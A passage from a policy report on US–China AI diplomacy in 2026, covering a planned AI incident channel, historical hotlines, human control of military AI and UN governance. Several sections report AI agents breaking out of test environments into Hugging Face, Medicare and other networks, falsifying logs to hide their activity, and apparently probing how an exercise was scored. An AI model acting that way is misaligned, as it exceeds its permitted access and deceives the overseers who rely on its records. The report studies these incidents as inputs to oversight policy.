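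The evidence so far is mixed on whether the relationship can withstand disputes over chip rules. The chip rule came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents still met and discussed AI, which suggests it can withstand at least one. If the 27 November round was planned and then cancelled, the rule would be a likely cause, but no public information connects the two.

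Expertise is also a problem, because the Treasury does not test AI models. CAISI, the American institute that does, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed with Bessent about chip restrictions. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the disagreement. But any serious exchange on testing would need to include CAISI's staff, and probably Chinese technical experts who do not work for He.

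### A start or a limit

Chinese specialists have mostly described the dialogue as a start. Li writes that it is "only" a beginning and that Beijing does not expect quick solutions. She hopes that work on research exchanges and technical standards can gradually expand cooperation between the two countries. Sun says that AI has now entered the main track of US–China talks. Diao Daming of Renmin University went further in China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), predicting that the two countries would be twin engines for global governance of AI. All three work at Chinese state institutions and were speaking just after a summit that their government considered a success, so their optimism is weaker evidence than the details they give. American reactions were cooler. CBS News reports that analysts saw no breakthrough at the summit but valued the working groups because they could keep disputes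 from escalating.

The main evidence that the dialogue may already be near the limit of what relations allow is the behaviour of the two governments. Trump refuses to slow down or share technology, and Washington tightened its chip rules in the month the dialogue was due to meet. Beijing wants those controls lifted and gains little by giving up its own options without getting anything in return. On this view, an exchange of opinions and a warning line are all that remain once both sides have ruled out significant concessions. Kyle Chan's doubts about an arms control treaty for AI also support this view, though a treaty would be much harder to achieve than a second meeting.

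The military memorandum agreed at the same summit shows how a modest promise can stall. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces would sign as soon as possible an understanding on preventing crises. Two months later they were still working on it, slowed by differences within the American administration, according to The Korea Times. That project had working groups that met regularly, whereas the AI dialogue has no known working group.

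The pessimists' view better explains what the two governments have done so far. It would look much weaker if the two sides started comparing tests of frontier models, because that would take technical staff, repeated meetings and some willingness to show a rival how much they know. A second session that only repeated the September language would support the pessimists.

### The dialogue against the five tests

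The 2026 dialogue's main improvement over Geneva is its greater authority. Bessent and He would still need written powers to bind their countries to a treaty, but the September talks showed that they can get a decision from their presidents within a week.

The new dialogue has some basis for continuity: a name, two known leaders and a place within consultations that had already reached their eighth round. Unlike the Geneva talks, it also had a date for its next meeting. But the founding texts provide for only that one meeting, and the consultations themselves depend on a trade truce.

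The dialogue's subject is less clear than it was in Geneva, where advanced systems were on the agenda. The September texts refer to the risks and benefits of AI in general, so a meeting could cover only the use of AI in factories and hospitals. Bessent's plan to discuss tests of advanced models would bring those systems into the dialogue if the Chinese side accepts it.

Neither government has promised to limit, disclose or change anything about its AI systems. They agreed to create an incident channel, but the agreement sets no deadline and does not oblige either side to send a warning. The clearest obligation in the founding texts is the date of the next meeting, which is also the only one an outsider could easily check. By early December, neither government had said publicly whether that meeting took place.

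## How an AI incident channel would work

Trump and Xi agreed in September to create an incident channel, but it was still only a plan in early December. Infocom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify a message or what the message would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

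The Shenzhen meeting two days later did not fill these gaps. After returning home, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. The guardrails might or might not include the channel.

In a working channel, a company that notices something has gone wrong would tell its government, which would judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. A duty office would then send a notice to the other government, which would confirm receipt and ask questions, and both governments would decide what to do. So far, the two governments have announced only that they will be able to send each other notices.

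### From the company to its government

Private companies build and run most frontier models, so a government will usually hear about an incident from the developer or the victim. Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly, but he has not said how the US government would learn of an incident. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

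American oversight of AI still relies heavily on AI companies' goodwill. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) writes that the US government merely encourages developers to give it access to their models, and that some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. She concludes that a channel between governments is pointless unless they also regulate the companies.

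A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

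This suggests that the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. If a Chinese ministry found an unknown agent in its network, Beijing could ask Washington whether it was American, and Washington could ask the few American companies able to build it to check their systems. That partly answers Al-Sayed's objection, because the channel would be useful even when no company had come forward. But American officials would still need prompt and honest answers from the companies, which are easier to get when the law requires them.

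### What counts as serious

Before the September summit, negotiators had a fairly broad scope in mind. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides might warn each other about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, or when an autonomous system had done something the other side could mistake for an attack. Neither idea appears in the texts the governments published after the summit, and Bessent has since referred only to "serious" incidents.

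The specialists VOA interviewed would set different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents with grave physical or economic consequences, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

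These thresholds would give different results for the 2026 incidents. In June, during an internal training and testing exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not have. Hugging Face is an American company, so a break-in there by American AI agents might not have involved China. Under the broader scope Reuters reported, the US might have had to tell China about both incidents.

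A low reporting threshold would produce earlier warnings, often before anyone was harmed, but there could be many notices, and each would be an admission of a security failure. A high threshold would be easier for both governments to accept, but many warnings would arrive after the damage. One compromise would be to require a short written notice for any unauthorized access across the border and an immediate call when it affects hospitals, power grids or military networks. Neither threshold would cover espionage, because both countries deliberately break into each other's networks and will not report their own operations. A victim could therefore infer very little from the absence of a notice.

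### Who would answer

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI has people who understand how models behave, but its job is testing models rather than answering urgent messages at any hour. Its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of research institutions and may not be able to speak for the Chinese government.

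China has put military AI under its existing arms control structure, while in the United States the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Bessent and He Lifeng run the dialogue and can reach their presidents, but they cannot watch for incident notices themselves. The office running the channel would probably need engineers to write and read the notices, and a duty official who could reach a minister at any hour.

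Confirming receipt is the easiest step, because a computer can do it. Answering the questions that follow is harder, because the officials on duty would have to reach the developer's engineers, get an answer and decide how much of it to pass on.

The channel would carry information that both governments normally protect. Triolo thinks it could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The most sensitive detail will often be the software flaw that let the agent in. If no fix exists, describing the flaw gives a rival a way into other networks, but keeping it secret leaves the victim exposed. A notice can also reveal what an unreleased model can do. EconoTimes reports that Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder them.

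The governments would also need to agree on how they may use a notice. An American company that expects Chinese state media to publish its mistake, or a Chinese developer that expects American sanctions, has a reason not to report an incident. The governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of fault and that the receiving side will keep it confidential for a set period. Neither government has announced such a rule.

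The two countries also have not announced what would happen after one side sends a notice. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a shared understanding of how to respond to one. As EconoTimes summarizes his argument, one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. At a minimum, the sender would need to stop the agent and the receiver would need to refrain from retaliating while both investigate.

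### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent on security puzzles in a closed environment. The agent finds a way onto the internet and, a few hours later, into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China. At two in the morning, the hospital's technicians notice strange logins from an American cloud provider. They take the patient records offline, and doctors start working on paper. By breakfast, officials in Beijing know that a fast, automated intrusion came from American servers, but not who launched it.

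A useful first notice could be very short. It would say that an American company's agent had entered the network, that nobody had ordered it to, when the company stopped it, and which addresses and accounts it used. The hospital could then block those addresses and look for anything the agent had left behind. The company would not have to hand over the model or describe how it works.

The table compares what Chinese officials would need to know in the first hours with how long similar facts took to emerge in 2026.

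| What Chinese officials would need to know | Why it matters within hours | How long it took in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent it was | Without this, they may suspect the American government | Hugging Face: OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began |
| Whether it was still running | The hospital has to decide which machines to disconnect | Hugging Face: OpenAI moved to contain the agents only after identifying them |
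| What it read or changed | Doctors need to know whether they can trust the records | Medicare: the breach was in June, and the press was reporting it by 23 September |
| What it was trying to do | This helps to distinguish an accident from an attack | Hugging Face: outside investigators published their findings more than six weeks later |

The dates are imperfect evidence because most of them record when the public found out, and companies may have told officials earlier. The nine days at Hugging Face are stronger evidence because OpenAI itself took that long to recognize its own agents. If the governments had required a first notice within 24 hours, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by eight days. This case may not be unusual. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic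 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Nine days would be far too long in the Chengdu case. The hospital might have recovered by then, but Chinese officials would have had to decide much sooner whether to blame the United States publicly or respond in kind.

### Accident or attack

Investigators trace an ordinary hack through a group's habits, such as the tools it reuses, the servers it rents and the hours its members work. These clues are less helpful when an AI agent carries out the hack. The agent may run on an American model that a criminal in a third country has rented or stolen, or on an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded. If Chinese officials recognized an American model in the hospital's network, they would know who had built it but not who was using it.

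Even knowing who operates an AI system may not reveal whether an intrusion was deliberate. An autonomous system can malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and its victim may struggle to tell these apart from an intrusion the operator ordered, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in, but it was not a random fault either. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

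An honest explanation may also be hard to prove. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the other government would want evidence. Logs are the obvious evidence, but at Hugging Face the agents had falsified some logs. An outside investigation would be more convincing, but the United States is unlikely to let Chinese investigators inspect OpenAI's systems.

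If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might also have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai gave this warning in proposals they published shortly before the September summit. Both had taken part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Jiang worries in particular that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

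Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. According to BOL News, officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" might be the most useful message, because it may be the only one an official can honestly give in the first hour.

A few minutes could matter so much because a misread incident could lead to nuclear escalation. Al-Sayed points out that military and nuclear command systems can be entangled, so an intrusion into one could look like an attack on the other. She also cites the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks.

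AI can also mislead the officials who have to judge the evidence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force. CNN described the intelligence as false. It is unclear whether the planned channel would cover a case like this, since no agent escaped and no company had an incident to report. Asking Beijing might have helped, though American commanders would have been reluctant to reveal their suspicions.

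### Earlier hotlines and warning systems

Governments have set up lines of this kind before, mostly after a crisis in which they lacked one. The table compares the closest precedents.

| Arrangement | Design | Duty to notify | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Text link between the two leaderships | None in the original agreement | Carried messages during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
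| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | Notices to affected countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes, for accidents whose radiation may cross a border | Japan reported Fukushima in 2011; no country reported a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | An office in each capital, staffed day and night, that sends messages in set formats | Yes, under separate arms control agreements | Exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START before Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 |
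| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Phone line between the two defence ministries | None | China declined an American request for a call in February 2023 |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments opened a hotline the following summer. It carried text instead of speech, which left less room for mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the coast of Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. An AI channel would have to do something very similar, but Johnson knew why his aircraft were in the air, while a president dealing with an AI incident might not know whose agent was responsible.

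In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement because it lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause.

The nuclear accident convention was a response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the convention, which requires a country to report the nature, time and exact location of such an accident without delay and to send further details as they become available. The United States and China are both parties to it. An AI agreement could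 also require a short first notice followed by updates.

The treaty's main weakness is that it relies on the responsible country to come forward. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were the source. An AI agent's actions would be harder to trace because they leave no comparable physical trail.

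Chernobyl also differs from the AI incidents of 2026 in what the responsible party knew. Soviet officials knew that a reactor had exploded and kept quiet, and a duty to notify is a reasonable remedy for that. OpenAI, however, did not recognize its own agents for nine days. For a duty to notify to work in such a case, governments would also have to make companies monitor their agents closely enough to notice when one escapes.

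Al-Sayed sees the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a useful but limited model. Their short, formatted messages are secure and quick to send, and she thinks working out similar formats for AI would force the governments to settle technical and organizational questions they might otherwise put off. But the centers pass on information about the governments' own actions, such as missile launches, which they fully understand. With AI, much of the information would come from companies.

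In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for warnings about cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to send Moscow a message about Russian interference in the American election. A routine office can therefore take on a new subject without a new treaty, although the 2016 message was an accusation rather than a question about an accident.

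### Unanswered calls

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. For hours, American diplomats could not get Chinese officials to take their calls, even though a phone link between the two presidents had existed since 1998. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

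The defence ministries opened their own line in 2008, but it did not ensure that both sides would talk in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The governments also disagreed about whether the balloon was a spying device, as Washington said, or a civilian airship that had drifted off course, as Beijing said.

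The question in both cases was whether the other side had acted deliberately, and an AI incident would raise the same question. Better equipment would not have helped, because the American calls could get through. Chinese strategists have often objected that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more frequent. Beijing has also used military contacts as a bargaining tool, suspending several in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. BOL News reports that experts have doubted the existing military line would work in a fast crisis.

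An AI channel might do somewhat better if technical staff ran it and used it for routine business. An engineer can confirm receipt of a standard form without making the kind of political decision a minister makes by taking a call during a crisis. Beijing would also sometimes be the side that needed an answer, because the agents' country of origin will vary. However, China has suspended working-level contacts before and could suspend an AI channel too.

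Frequent testing would at least show whether anyone was answering. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline sent each other test messages around the clock. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had announced a test of the AI channel.

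## Military AI and human control of weapons

Human control of weapons is the only AI subject on which American and Chinese leaders have described a specific limit that both accept. In Lima in November 2024, they put in writing a limit concerning nuclear weapons. Two years later, in Shenzhen, they apparently agreed on another for major military operations of any kind, but only American officials have described it in any detail.

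### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two governments' readouts of the earlier Geneva talks had not matched.

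The Lima statement requires human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not over the systems that warn leaders of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. If software had replaced Petrov, a human leader would still have made the final decision, as the statement requires, but might have based it on a false warning.

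The Lima statement committed the United States to little that was new. In 2022, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons, which covers work like Petrov's. The statement was a bigger step for China, which had long resisted talks on nuclear arms. Officials from the two countries resumed such talks in November 2023, but the talks soon stalled.

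A UN vote in 2025 showed how little the Lima statement had settled. The General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons, including its communications. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 countries voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The United States was one of the nine, but China was not. The United States may still support human control of nuclear launches, since it promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, as did Britain and France, which also voted against the resolution. The three countries may have objected to the UN making demands about their command systems.

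### The Shenzhen understanding

Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the presidents met. He was at Trump's side when the meeting opened, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, so he was probably a direct witness.

However, The Straits Times reported that he described the agreement in three different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a single shot, while the last might cover only the order to begin a major operation.

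The Chinese readout uses none of this wording. It contains only Xi's general call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He made the same call at the White House in September, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and neither side announced a limit on military AI then. The Chinese text is therefore compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. The governments published no joint text, and VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

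A statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons that same week lends some support to Bessent's account. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. But this claim also comes from the American side, and discussing the need for control is weaker than agreeing on a limit.

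### What a human would have to approve

Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major" or what a person has to do to be "involved". Antena 3 reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If an AI system chose every target in a campaign of that size, much would depend on how those two words were defined.

In one version, a general approves the whole campaign the evening before by signing a plan that sets the area, duration, kinds of target and acceptable risk to civilians. For the next 24 hours, the system finds targets and fires at them without further approval. If it mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher 15 hours in, nobody sees the error before the strike. The campaign complies with Bessent's narrowest wording because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it breaks a rule about "any military decisions" because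 the system chose the tanker on its own.

In the other version, a person approves each strike. At a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, a single general could do little more than click to approve. But 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each target, and an air force able to strike on that scale could probably spare them. Delay is the bigger problem, since a mobile launcher may drive away within those ten minutes.

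Speed is a major reason armed forces want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's military hopes to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approves every strike after only a glance at the recommendation has little control over them.

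The word "major" could exclude small operations with serious consequences. A single drone sinking a coastguard ship near Taiwan would be a tiny operation, but it could start a war. However, a strict rule requiring human control of every military decision would ban guns that both navies have for shooting down incoming missiles. These guns fire automatically once a sailor has switched them on, because a person would react too slowly. Neither government is likely to have intended to ban them.

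The two governments' conduct at the UN suggests that both could accept human approval of a whole campaign. In September, American and Russian delegates struck a requirement from a UN draft that a human check AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine.

Chinese officials sound strict about human control of weapons, but China has proposed a narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to a security conference in Singapore in May 2026, said that the final decision on weapon systems must remain in human hands, according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. The UN definition that China proposed in 2018 included only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Weapons used in a campaign that a commander could call off at any point would fall outside that definition.

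### Summits, declarations and votes

Other governments have tried to set written limits on military AI, but the United States and China have rarely supported the same text. The table lists the main attempts outside the UN weapons talks in Geneva.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action from the military AI summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
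| 2023 | US Political Declaration on military AI | Wrote it | Did not join |
| November 2023 | UN committee resolution asking for views and a report on autonomous weapons | In favour | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action from the summit in Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| 2025 | UN resolution setting up informal exchanges on military AI | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
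| February 2026 | Twenty principles from the summit in A Coruña, Spain | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| October 2026 | UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |

The three summits belong to a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 governments endorsed each of the first two texts, which were general and had no legal force. China endorsed the one from The Hague, although The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that it endorsed neither. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration.

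The A Coruña principles were also non-binding but more concrete. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight, "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that do not accept them.

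The American declaration of 2023 set out voluntary standards for military AI, and more than 50 countries have joined it. It asks them to test their systems thoroughly, have senior officials review the riskiest uses and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version, published in February, also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but American officials dropped that passage from the final version in November. A year later, Biden got Xi to agree to a narrower commitment of this kind.

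American policy then changed under Trump. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed in committee by 164 votes to five, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It voted against the 2026 resolution, but that resolution made much greater demands, so the vote could reflect the text as much as the change of president. The 2025 vote is better evidence of a policy change, because the United States opposed a resolution that did little more than invite governments to talk.

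### The UN weapons talks

The Geneva talks are the only ones in which the United States and China are both working towards an international instrument on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

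In September 2026, after three years of work, the experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called their final report "significantly watered down". A March draft had proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That phrase would not settle the question of the thousand strikes either, because a government could argue that one approval was appropriate for the whole campaign.

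The member states met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty, and seven countries proposed starting negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned for the drafting to take five years.

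The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed on the last morning to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The experts may recommend making it binding but are not required to, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

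Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the meeting, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Antena 3 reports that China was among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, although it had abstained on the call for negotiations a month earlier. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls the Chinese position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Meng had said in May that China would support a binding instrument "when conditions are mature", which lets Beijing decide when that is. China also risked little by sounding open in November, since Russian and American opposition made a binding mandate unlikely.

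### The defence channels

The published accounts of the two military working group meetings that November do not mention AI. The crisis communications group, meeting in Washington for the fourth time, discussed how to carry out the presidents' agreements and avoid misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime group in Shanghai reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027.

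These accounts are only summaries, and officials may have discussed AI without announcing it. The Shanghai meeting also began before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so it offered little opportunity to follow up on their understanding. Still, these are the groups where officers could discuss what happens when an uncrewed vessel meets a warship. More senior contacts are also growing. The Korea Times reports that talks between theatre commanders have resumed after a two-year freeze and that Washington has been preparing a visit to China by Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary.

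### The declaration with Russia

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In a joint declaration, they repeated a line from a 1985 US–Soviet statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

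The declaration does not mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb points out in an article that prints the whole text. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the text Newsbomb printed contains no such pledge.

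The three leaders could have repeated the Lima sentence and extended it to Russia. The promised dialogue might still lead to this, but it has no date, format or level of representation yet.

### A limit without a forum

The Lima and Shenzhen statements have high authority because presidents made them, but poor continuity because neither came with a follow-up meeting. The military working groups meet regularly but have not publicly taken up either statement. The UN experts have a two-year mandate, though Russia, the United States and China could each block the result.

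Military AI overlaps only partly with frontier AI. A drone can recognize tanks using a small, cheap model. Frontier models matter more for planning and intelligence, which a rule about who decides to fire a weapon would not cover. Meng said in Singapore that large models were playing a growing role in wartime decisions.

The Lima statement is a stronger commitment than the Shenzhen understanding, though neither is a treaty. A country that let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon would plainly break the Lima commitment. The two governments would have to define "major" and "involved" before anyone could show that a country had broken the Shenzhen understanding.

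Neither commitment includes a way to verify compliance, and human control is unusually hard to verify. Missile wreckage looks the same whether or not a person approved the strike. The evidence would be in software and logs, which armed forces do not show to rivals. The two governments could at least explain their approval procedures to each other, much as the A Coruña principles suggest, but neither has signed those principles.

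## The United Nations and China's proposed world AI organisation

The UN deals with civilian AI separately from the weapons talks in Geneva. Its work began in 2023 with a group of outside experts and has since led to a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but in July 2026 it also founded its own organisation in Shanghai. The United States allowed the UN bodies to be created in August 2025 but began opposing them within months.

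### The Secretary-General's experts

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 and gave it a year to recommend how countries could govern AI together. He chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies and universities but served in a personal capacity, so the body was closer to unofficial talks than to diplomacy.

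The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had well-placed members from both countries. The Chinese members included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. The American members included Alondra Nelson, who had run Biden's White House science office, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas of Spain.

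The members published an interim report in under two months. They then held 18 sessions on particular topics with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions and surveyed about 350 experts on AI's risks. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus. No member had to endorse every point, so the membership list is not evidence that the Chinese and American experts agreed on any one proposal.

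The report's argument for giving the UN a role relies heavily on a count. The members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries had endorsed each one:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
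- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Seven countries, including the United States, had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The first number is less striking than it looks because only G7 members could join a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have had a full score. The figure of 118 is sounder because it includes only countries that missed every initiative. But the count leaves out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country has endorsed. It is also much stronger evidence that poorer countries are excluded than that China is, since China belongs to the G20 and signed the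 Bletchley declaration.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

Guterres had asked the members to consider whether the world needed a new international agency for AI. They did not recommend one. After consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

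The Advisory Body also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. The agency's founding bargain offered countries help with peaceful nuclear power in return for guarantees that they would not build nuclear weapons. Those weapons are expensive and hard to hide, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be cheaper and easier to hide.

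The members left the question open, however, and named three developments that could justify a stronger institution: AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence as the researchers define it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 came fairly close to the first, though OpenAI eventually moved to contain its agents. The members also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

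The table follows their seven recommendations to late 2026. The record is much clearer for the panel and the dialogue than for the others.

| Recommendation | What the members wanted | State in late 2026 |
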